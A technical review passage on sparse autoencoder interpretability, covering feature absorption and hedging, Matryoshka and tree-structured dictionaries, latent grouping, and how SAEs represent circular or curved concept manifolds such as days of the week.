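Chanin and colleagues designed the first-letter study, cited earlier for its precision and recall figures, to find absorption in real models. A word implies its first letter, so a latent for a single word could be a child of a latent for a letter. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained probes on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They examined the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and trained their own SAEs for the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

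In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

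To find out whether the model uses that component, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then took the S direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the test. The latent's effect disappeared, so the model had been relying on the S component and not on the rest of what the latent represents.

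To measure how common such cases are, they first use the F1-jump test to find each letter's main latents, of which there may be several. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent, and estimate the effect of removing each active latent. They count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1. Then

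absorption rate = absorbed words / words with that letter that the probe detects

Every SAE tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers.

The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting cases, though they report that any required lead between 0.5 and 3 should work as well. The rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

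### Measurements on later SAEs

*SAEBench* replaces the removal test with a calculation that works at any layer. If w is the probe's direction, a latent with activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ adds aᵢ(dᵢ · w) of it. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents that add a positive amount. On a word where the main latents add less of w than the model's activation contains, the score is

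A / (A + M)

and on other words it is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. In the worked example it would be 1 on inputs with the child and 0 on the parent's other cases, which averages to 0.2, the same as the lost recall. Unlike the original rate, this score includes partial absorption. At the default settings, however, even a latent that overlaps with the probe by chance adds to A.

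Across more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, absorption increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. It increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Raising L0 reduced absorption. Gemma Scope 2, the newer collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

More training does not seem to remove absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured absorption in BatchTopK SAEs with about 64,000 latents, trained on Qwen3-8B. With an L0 of about 86, the absorbed fraction was 2.6% after 5 million training tokens, 5.6% after 50 million and 12.0% after 500 million. A second way of choosing the training data gave a less regular trend at the smaller budgets. It is hard to judge how much of this is noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks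 Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's other scores and found that two did badly, but it left out absorption because that score diagnoses one specific failure.

Most of the direct evidence concerns spelling, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It also reports a stricter score for full absorption, where the main latents are off and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction.

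Peng and colleagues give the clearest breakdown by child, following the prefix "a" through SAEs of different sizes on an embedding model. For each longer prefix, the table shows the share of cases in which a latent fired.

| SAE size and latent | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, latent for "a" | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048, latent for "a" | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
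| 2,048, latent for "ab" | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, latent for "ap" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, latent for "as" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The "a" latent lost most of its recall on exactly the three prefixes that had gained their own latents. Those latents' directions also had a clear component along the "a" direction, as expected under absorption.

### Feature hedging

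A smaller dictionary avoids this loss of recall by having no latents for the children, but their directions then end up in the parent's latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe this as a separate distortion called feature hedging. It occurs when an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features. That latent mixes in part of the other feature because doing so lowers the average reconstruction error.

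The worked example shows why. Suppose the SAE has a single latent and no offsets. If the latent points along p, it rebuilds the 8% of inputs without the child perfectly and misses c on the other 2%, for an average squared error of 0.020. Tilting it towards c by an angle θ makes the common case slightly worse and the rare case better:

error = 0.08 sin²θ + 0.02 (1 − sin 2θ)

The error is smallest, at 0.0153, when the angle is about 13 degrees. At that angle, the latent contains 0.24 units of c for each unit of p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on features with the same conditional probability, where the child is active in a fifth of the cases in which the parent is, and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the tilted latent fires no more often than the pure one.

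Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature. When the correlation was weakly positive, either a strong sparsity penalty or a second latent prevented hedging. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix them, but the SAE's learned offset absorbed some of the missing feature's direction.

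| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, at least nearly always | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents in the dictionary | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Parent's encoder | Gains a negative amount of the child | Gains a positive amount of the child |
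| Decoder | The child's direction gains the parent; the parent's stays clean | The parent's direction gains the child |
| Larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

The two rows on the encoder and decoder describe a parent and child. Hedging changes a single latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption makes the parent's encoder and decoder differ.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents' decoder directions contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts. The measure is the average change in the old decoder directions along the new latents' directions, minus the change along random directions. It uses the decoder because absorption would not change the parent's decoder direction.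 On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent CSS scripts in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such scripts.

### Why no dictionary size avoids both

Concepts differ greatly in frequency, so a dictionary of any realistic size has latents for some child concepts but not others. The missing children cause hedging. Adding latents for them removes that distortion but lets the new latents absorb their parents. A dictionary size that suits one parent concept can therefore be too small or too large for others.

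Hedging and absorption have opposite signs in the encoder, so one might be used to cancel the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried this in a small Matryoshka SAE by adjusting the weight of a loss that requires the parent's latent to reconstruct inputs on its own. With three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest.

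Lost parent latents return in the largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues, which seems to contradict this. But they also raised the limit on active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest, so size alone may not explain the return. When they gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit, the dip at middle sizes disappeared for the prefix "a". When the limit leaves room for both latents, the faithful code is as good as the absorbing one.

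The theory also assumes that a child can be stronger than its parent. The absorbing code then fails on some inputs, because the parent's latent would need a negative activation to correct the ratio. This argument against absorption does not apply where children are always weaker. Raising the L0 limit can also create a different problem, as first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision. The evidence therefore supports choosing the size and L0 together, but does not identify a pair of values that works for every concept.

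### Adding the absorbing children to the group

Absorption moves the parent's information to other latents, so a group can recover it. In the worked example, the parent concept is present in 10% of inputs. Its own latent fires on 8%, and the child's latent fires on the other 2%. Counting the parent as present when either latent fires gives 100% recall with no loss of precision. In the data on the prefix "a", adding the three child latents would raise recall from 0.24 to at least 0.87 for "ab", from 0.34 to at least 0.89 for "ap", and from 0.39 to at least 0.78 for "as".

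Estimating the parent's strength takes more care. It is 1 on every input that contains the parent, but adding the two latents' activations gives 1 without the child and 1.41 with it. Each activation needs a weight equal to how much of the parent's direction the latent carries:

strength = Σ aᵢ (dᵢ · p)

For the child's latent this is √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which is correct. The weights matter more in real SAEs, where latent 1085 must fire five times as strongly as the main S latent to add the same amount of S.

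The child's own information also causes a problem when a researcher wants to remove the parent. Setting both latents to zero deletes c along with p, just as switching off latent 1085 would remove both the initial S and the identity of the word "short". Subtracting only the p component from each latent leaves the child intact. The extra information is less of a problem for detecting the parent, because in the SAE's training data the parent is nearly always present when a latent that absorbs it is active. Other kinds of text, however, may contain the child without the parent.

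Finding the child latents is the harder problem. Suppose ten children, each present in 0.2% of inputs, together cause the same loss as the one child above. Adding one of them raises F1 only from 0.89 to 0.90, so the F1-jump test would miss them all. It misses any concept spread thinly over many latents. A search for latents with similar directions would do little better, because absorbing latents typically had cosine similarities of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter probes, far below the thresholds used to match latents between dictionaries.

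With labels, the best way to find absorbing latents is to examine the cases that the probe detects and the main latents miss. The active latents that contribute most to the probe's direction on those cases are candidates for the group. This method finds only children that occur in the labelled data, and for a safety-relevant concept, the others lead to missed alarms. Without labels, a mismatch between encoder and decoder can be used instead. Chanin and colleagues suggest using it to detect absorption, and perhaps to recover hierarchies, but note that it may have other causes. In the worked example, the parent's and child's decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the parent's encoder does not respond to the child's direction.

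### An error or a compressed code

Absorption is arguably not an error. The child implies the parent, so a separate signal for the parent is redundant, just as someone who says "labrador" need not add "dog". In the worked example, the absorbing code loses no information and uses fewer latents. Dorrell's finding that the training objective favours absorption supports this view. On Qwen3-8B, absorption rises with longer training, which is also consistent with the SAE getting closer to its optimum.

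Absorption can be called an error because researchers use SAEs to find the units a model works with, and the test on "short" suggests that absorption hides one. The model used the S direction to name the letter, and the rest of latent 1085 had no noticeable effect on that task. Latent 1085 therefore combines two things that the model can use separately. Anyone who labels latent 6510 "starts with S" will also be wrong about words they have no reason to suspect.

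The compression argument explains why absorption happens, but it does not justify reading the parent latent alone. A reader can infer "dog" from "labrador" only if they know that labradors are dogs. An SAE does not come with a list of such implications, and its decoder directions give only hints of them. The compression can also lose information, as partial absorption shows. When strengths vary, the parent latent has to fire weakly to correct the child latent, but it cannot fire below some strength.

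Some authors use the word "absorption" for a different compression that discards the children altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare a dictionary that has only a parent direction with one that has only its children. If k children are active, each with a component of length α of its own, the parent-only code leaves an error of α²k and uses one latent, while the other code has no error and uses k. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the parent-only code is at least as cheap when

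λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For two active children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With one active child, the code that has an error never has the lower loss, because both codes use a single latent. A group cannot fix this kind of absorption for someone who wants to detect a child, because no latent in the dictionary encodes what distinguishes that child.

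## Hierarchies of concepts and dictionaries designed to keep them

Adding a parent latent's children to its group recovers the cases the parent misses because of absorption, but this requires finding the children first. An ordinary SAE is a flat list of latents that doesn't record which latents are children of which. Researchers have tried to infer these links from when latents fire and from their directions. They have also changed the training to preserve general latents or to record the links in the dictionary.

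### When one latent is the parent of another

Every dog is an animal, so a "dog" latent should fire only when an "animal" latent does. The usual test for a parent p and a child c measures this directly:

coverage(p, c) = inputs on which both fire / inputs on which c fires

If coverage exceeds a chosen threshold, c counts as a child of p. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that unrelated latents can pass this test. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, they found a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens and had no evident meaning. Many narrow latents fired only when it did, so it had perfect coverage of unrelated concepts. Weak activations also cause errors. The test counted a latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat" as a child of one that responds mainly to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". The time latent was slightly active on the political words,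 and coverage treats any activation above zero as firing.

Coverage also misses true children, including those most important to add to a group. In the absorbing code of the worked example, the parent's latent never fires together with the child's, so their coverage is zero. A search by coverage therefore finds children whose latents fire alongside the parent's but misses those whose latents fire in its place.

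Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. Let d\* be the direction of the child concept in the model's activations, with length 1. Then

score(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the two latents. The score is high only if both directions help to rebuild the child concept. To estimate d\*, the researchers train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child's latent fires. The time latent scored well with two genuine children, one of which fires on "Monday", and much worse with the political latent.

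The reconstruction condition is not enough on its own either. A latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the "Monday" probe better than the time latent did. Cao and colleagues rely on coverage to exclude such cases.

The score also depends on how the probe is trained. In the worked example, the activations are 0, p and p + c, and the widest-margin linear classifier for the child points along c alone. The parent's score would then be zero, even though the pair is a perfect hierarchy. The probes for real child concepts evidently kept some of the parent's direction, but a sharper probe might not.

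### A parent direction and a region of children

The reconstruction condition assumes that the activation for a child concept contains the parent's direction. This agrees with a geometric picture that Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, and which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, use as the basis for a new kind of SAE. In this picture, a concept such as "dog" has two representations. One is a direction that indicates whether the input is about a dog at all. The other is a polytope (a shape with flat sides and corners) in a low-dimensional subspace, where each breed is a point. The full representation of a breed is a sum:

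corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

The second term distinguishes a corgi from other dogs and has little meaning without the first. The worked example has the same structure, with p as "dog" and c as the second term. The second terms for different breeds need not be perpendicular. For three breeds, they could point to the corners of a triangle, which takes up two dimensions instead of three.

If the picture is right, a faithful dictionary has a parent latent that fires on every dog and child latents that add only what distinguishes one kind of dog from another, so the parent and child directions would have little in common. Cao and colleagues collected pairs with perfect coverage and found an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.06 in a TopK SAE and 0.04 in their own design. Some of those pairs were probably spurious, but a search for a parent's nearest neighbours would clearly miss most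 latents that fire only when the parent does.

Experiments on the model's output suggest that the parent's direction is spread across the family. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and added directions for them to the activations of the small model Pythia-160m. Adding the parent's direction made the correct parent category more likely, and subtracting it made that category less likely. A child's direction produced the same median shift. They conclude that the effect comes from a subspace shared by the family rather than from a unique parent latent. Absorption would produce the same result, because a child's latent that has absorbed the parent carries the parent's direction. Under either explanation, someone who wants to control the general concept has to account for the whole family.

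### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption lowers the loss because the child's latent is always available to do the parent's work. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, removes that guarantee. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full dictionary. For each input, the encoder computes all the activations once. The decoder then makes n reconstructions. The first uses only the first m₁ latents, the second uses the first m₂, and so on. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

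L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

A further term, omitted here, prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive. The first m₁ latents are used in every reconstruction, including one that uses no others, which favours broad, common concepts. Later latents are used only in the larger reconstructions and can represent more specific concepts.

Suppose the first reconstruction in the worked example can use only the parent's latent. If that latent is inactive whenever the child is present, all of p + c is missing on 2% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.04. If it fires on those inputs, only c is missing and the error is 0.02. Absorption therefore adds 0.02 to the reconstruction error. With an L1 penalty on both reconstructions, absorption still reduces the penalty by 0.032λ, so the faithful code has the lower total loss when λ is below about 0.63.

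This protection works only if a boundary separates the parent from the child. If both are among the first m₁ latents, every reconstruction can use both, and training encourages absorption as much as before. One version of the design draws the sizes at random for each batch, which moves the boundaries. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, however, fixed sizes did slightly better.

In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a parent latent split when the SAE was larger. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but its general latent still fired on them.

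The dictionaries trained for Gemma 2 2B have 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. The table compares them with BatchTopK SAEs on the first-letter task and on reconstruction, at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Worse reconstruction is expected because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. It may matter little in practice, since feeding the reconstructions back into the language model gave predictions about as good as with other SAEs, at least at higher L0. Training took about 50% longer.

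Matryoshka SAEs also did better on 35 labelled tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, where probes on a single Matryoshka latent beat probes on a single BatchTopK latent at every L0. Two further tests measure concept erasure. The first removes the latents for one class and measures whether a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes do not. The second trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, nurses are always women, then measures whether removing the gender latents makes it better at recognising the profession. Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternative designs on both tests. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they held steady or improved on nearly every measure, while other designs often got worse.

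A Matryoshka SAE thus nearly removes the need for a group to represent a concept like "starts with S". But it doesn't identify a general latent's children. A latent's position in the order only roughly indicates how general it is, and a researcher who wants to find a latent's children still has to search for them with coverage and reconstruction scores. The coverage test should work better here than in a standard SAE, because fewer children stop their parents from firing.

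### Parent latents that contain parts of their children

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, which makes them prone to hedging. The same loss that discourages absorption therefore also pushes the parent latent's direction towards the child's. When a parent has several children, its latent picks up part of each child's direction, and each child's latent then has to cancel the parts that belong to its siblings.

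For anyone using the parent latent as a detector, tilting is a milder fault than absorption, because a tilted latent still fires on every case of the parent concept. But its strength is harder to interpret, because it responds more strongly to some children than to plain cases of the parent. It can also fire on a child-like input that lacks the parent, and steering with it adds a little of every child.

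After their small experiment on balancing hedging against absorption, Chanin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B. They used five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and weighted each dictionary's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger dictionary's. They trained ten SAEs for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost loss a weight of 0.32, did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on probing, splitting and the first of the two erasure tests, and absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on the second erasure test, which uses biased data, and the researchers could not explain why two tests of the same ability disagreed.

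Keeping the parent latent can also make the SAE drop the latents of weak children. For two active children, each with a component of length α = 0.5, the parent-only code of Zhang and colleagues lowers the total loss when the penalty per active latent, λ, exceeds 0.5. If the inner loss keeps the parent's latent in place, each child's latent must lower the loss on its own. Firing it removes an error of α² but adds a penalty of λ, so the SAE does better without it when λ exceeds α², which is 0.25 here. This calculation assumes that the parent's latent points exactly along the parent's direction, which hedging prevents, so it is only a guide for a trained SAE.

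*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also holds that Matryoshka training leaves some of these problems unsolved. It proposes further training to reduce redundancy and make the meanings of latents more stable.

### Dictionaries with the links built in

Muchane and colleagues turn Park's geometry into an architecture. An ordinary TopK SAE forms the top level, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own with 16 or 64 sublatents. The reconstruction is a sum over the top-level latents that fire:

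x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) )

Here zⱼ is the activation of top-level latent j and dⱼ is its direction. The matrix Vⱼ maps the model's activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE selects one sublatent. Uⱼ then maps the result back. A sublatent can contribute only if its parent fires. An additional loss, weighted at 0.1, trains the top level to reconstruct the input by itself, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

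Each group consists of a top-level latent and its sublatents. One top-level latent represents marriage, and its sublatents represent divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another represents the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sublatent for Stanford. The small SAE selects a sublatent even when none is relevant, but the selected sublatent's activation is then usually weak. Selection alone is therefore poor evidence that a sublatent's concept is present, and a detector would need to consider how strongly the sublatent activates.

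Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations of Gemma 2 2B from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The design matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE that took four times as much compute to run, partly because up to 32 sublatents fire per token in addition to the 32 top-level latents. The design also showed less absorption on the first-letter task, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

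A separate test looked for duplicate latents across languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets with the new design, compared with 9.8 with a standard SAE. The improvement was similar for all six pairs of languages, but many duplicates remain.

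None of these tests measures whether the sublatents match named child concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) comes closer by applying a similar SAE to image classifiers that predict labelled concepts. Its synthetic kitchen scenes have known ingredients, such as apples, and known varieties, such as red apples. Hill and colleagues used the SAE's latents to label the training images, then trained a new model to predict those labels. On average, the new model's score for a discovered concept ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 80% of the time for ingredients and 79% for varieties. These averages are somewhat inflated because they exclude discovered concepts that matched no known one at 70% or better.

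The Tree SAE allows more than two levels. Cao and colleagues divide the latents into layers and assign each latent a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or a root that is always active. If a latent's parent is inactive, the latent is set to zero regardless of its own encoder's output. Like a Matryoshka SAE, the tree is trained to reconstruct the input from the first layer alone, then from the first two, and so on. If a latent has not fired for ten million tokens, the training procedure can move it to another parent, preferably one that fires often or leaves a large error.

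In a comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, slightly worse at avoiding composite latents, and better at reconstruction. A test of the links counted pairs of latents whose directions were both among the five most similar to a probe for the child. Tree SAEs had substantially more of these pairs. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases. But some of the tree's links failed the reconstruction condition, and the strict gating left more dead latents than other designs had.

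In a gated SAE, a child latent can fire only when its parent does, so counting the concept as present when any member of the group fires gives exactly the parent's recall. The children help identify the kind of case, but they can't recover cases the parent misses. The fact that the parent fires every time the child does is also no longer evidence that the link is real, because the architecture guarantees it.

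### Grouping latents by their directions

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy from the bottom up. A standard SAE learns narrow latents from the model's activations, and a second SAE reconstructs their decoder directions, as in a meta-SAE. But the two SAEs train together, so the second can influence which latents the first learns. Each narrow latent has one parent; for example, latents for trucks and jeeps share a parent that represents vehicles.

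The resulting group of latents has no general detector. The second SAE takes directions as input, so its "vehicle" unit never fires on an image. Detecting vehicles requires combining the members' activations, and Zhao and colleagues don't test a rule for combining them.

They measure whether the members of a group have similar meanings. For each latent, they average the embeddings of the images that activate it, weighted by how strongly each image does so, and then compute the mean cosine similarity between members. Across three vision-language models and four sets of images, the average was between 0.74 and 0.99, higher than for Matryoshka SAEs in all twelve cases. On one model and dataset, SAE++ reached 0.78, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary clustering method applied to the latents' directions. Clustering therefore achieves most of the coherence without the new architecture. The measure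 ignores coverage, so a "vehicle" group made up of two truck latents would score very well even though it doesn't cover buses.

The steering experiment gives more direct evidence for treating a group as a unit. For each of ten groups, the researchers added or suppressed a concept while Qwen3-VL described 100 images. Four language models judged whether the descriptions changed as intended.

| What was steered | Insertion succeeded | Suppression succeeded |
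|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random concepts | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matched Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single latent in SAE++ | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The whole group worked better than its best member under every judge, although that one latent already accounted for most of the effect.

Grouping latents by direction works best when the latents for sibling concepts share a component. In an ordinary SAE they often do, because splitting and absorption put the parent concept's direction into each child's latent. In a dictionary that keeps the parent separate, the children's latents contain only their differences, so their directions may not show that they are related. Methods like SAE++ are therefore better suited to dictionaries with the splitting and absorption that Matryoshka training reduces.

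### Concepts with two parents

A red apple is both an apple and a red thing, but a tree can put it under only one of them. If a gated SAE places the red-apple latent under "apple", a search of the "red" branch will not find it, and it cannot activate when the apple latent wrongly fails to activate. Adding a second copy under "red" brings back the duplicates that the design was meant to avoid. Stanford presents the same problem because it is both a university and a place in the Bay Area. Such cases are probably common, since Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split between dictionary sizes.

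Zhao and colleagues argue that the structure of Matryoshka SAEs makes them vulnerable to bad early latents. An early latent takes part in every later reconstruction, so if it represents something irrelevant, the error affects all levels, whereas a wrong parent in SAE++ affects only one latent. Their proof assumes a simplified linear model and relies on counting the same bad direction once for each level that uses it. Sharing early latents also has the advantage that a later "red apple" latent can fire alongside both "red" and "apple", and a researcher can assign it to both groups.

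## Concepts that occupy a subspace or a curved surface

A tree can record that Tuesday is a day of the week, but not that it comes between Monday and Wednesday, or that Monday follows Sunday. Language models also represent this order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in a day, year, age, temperature or colour, and examined the activations at layer 19. The activations for days lay on a circle, and those for years lay on a helix. Ages and temperatures each followed a line or curve. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue and lightness as its two coordinates.

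A single direction represents most of these concepts poorly, because an activation can only become stronger or weaker along it. A straight line never returns to its start, so it cannot represent the cycle of the days of the week. Colour needs at least two numbers to describe it. A direction can rank ages from young to old, but if the ages lie along a bent curve, the step from 10 to 20 has a different direction from the step from 60 to 70.

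The arrangement also affects what the model writes. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations for each part of a concept's range, then shifted an activation in small steps from one average to the next. As the activation moved from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. Points between the averages therefore have sensible effects, although this does not prove that the model uses the whole circle in its calculations.

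### A circle covered by arcs

Suppose a model represents the day as a point on a circle of radius 1, x = (cos θ, sin θ). Two perpendicular directions span the plane of this circle, but an ordinary latent cannot have a negative activation, so latents pointing at 0° and 90° can reconstruct only the quarter of the circle between them. Reconstructing the whole circle takes at least three latents, or four if they point in both directions along two perpendicular axes.

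Using more than four lowers the L1 penalty. If n latents are evenly spaced and each point is an exact sum of the two nearest directions, the average sum of activations is

(n / π) tan(π / n)

| Latents | Share of the circle on which each fires | Average L1 cost | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.97 |

All three codes reconstruct the circle perfectly, so the extra latents add no information about the day. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs of these three sizes on points from a circle. A real encoder can only approximate the ideal code, but the latents covered the circle with overlapping arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

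A limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent may fire on each point, keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. For a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional subspace at distance t from the origin, with at most k active latents and an allowed error of ε, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

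(t / ε)^((d − k) / k)

Once k reaches d, however, d directions are enough. This bound holds even if activations can be negative, so the ban on negative values is not the only cause of tiling. The paper also proves that, if the L1 penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction inside the subspace lowers the loss, even when the existing directions span it. That proof assumes the best possible activations and does not cover TopK SAEs.

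### Sums of points on surfaces

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis by modelling an activation as a sum of points:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each m is a point on one concept's surface, and only a few of the many surfaces contribute to any given input. "Surface" here includes lines and curves, and the term in the literature for all of them is "manifolds". If every surface is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the usual sum of directions, each scaled by its strength.

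Specifying a position on a curved surface can take fewer numbers than the dimension of the subspace the surface spans. A position on a circle takes one number, but the circle spans two dimensions. A position on a helix also takes one number, but the helix spans three. The dimension of the subspace determines how many directions are needed to reconstruct the surface.

An SAE captures a surface if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. For a surface in a k-dimensional subspace, there must be a group S of at most k latents such that

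‖m − Σ fᵢ(m) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in S

for every point m on the surface. As before, fᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ its direction. The same few latents then act as coordinates, and their activations change smoothly as the concept's value changes.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens. The dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span exactly the subspace of the surface, and the SAE must reconstruct the surface with a small error. The absolute value of the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must also stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and 1/5 for a helix (k = 3). Under these conditions, the group of k latents captures the surface with an error proportional to the SAE's reconstruction error.

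The theorem replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time to fit what remains of the activation. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this procedure can use negative coefficients. Without them, an SAE needs at least three directions in the plane to cover a circle around the origin. Among any three lines in a plane, two meet at 60 degrees or less, so the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.5 in absolute value, which violates the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore describes when a compact group would work, but gives little reason to expect an ordinary SAE to learn one.

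### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

In compact capture, every latent in the group helps to reconstruct every point. In shattering, each latent has its own region of the surface and rarely fires with the others, as in a dictionary with one latent for each day. In dilution, which lies between the two, several latents fire at each point and the set changes gradually along the surface, so the whole group is much larger than the number of dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

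Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They made 48 surfaces of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each at random in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four surfaces. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. For each surface, they chose the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of the surface they reconstructed.

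Reconstruction from these small groups was best with about four active latents. At the lowest limit on active latents, surfaces shared latents and were split across unrelated groups. At high limits, many redundant latents fired at each point. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the middle range as compact capture, but four active latents for four surfaces average one each, and most of the surfaces need two to four dimensions, so their groups cannot usually all fire together. The peak shows that a few latents carried much of a surface, which is weaker than the definition of capture. The statistical links between latents of one surface were clearest with roughly 8 to 16 active latents.

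The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. As they added latents to the group for a concept, the reconstruction of its surface kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions, and then levelled off. None of the designs tended to learn a compact group. Their latents showed dilution, with each firing on a limited range that overlapped with others.

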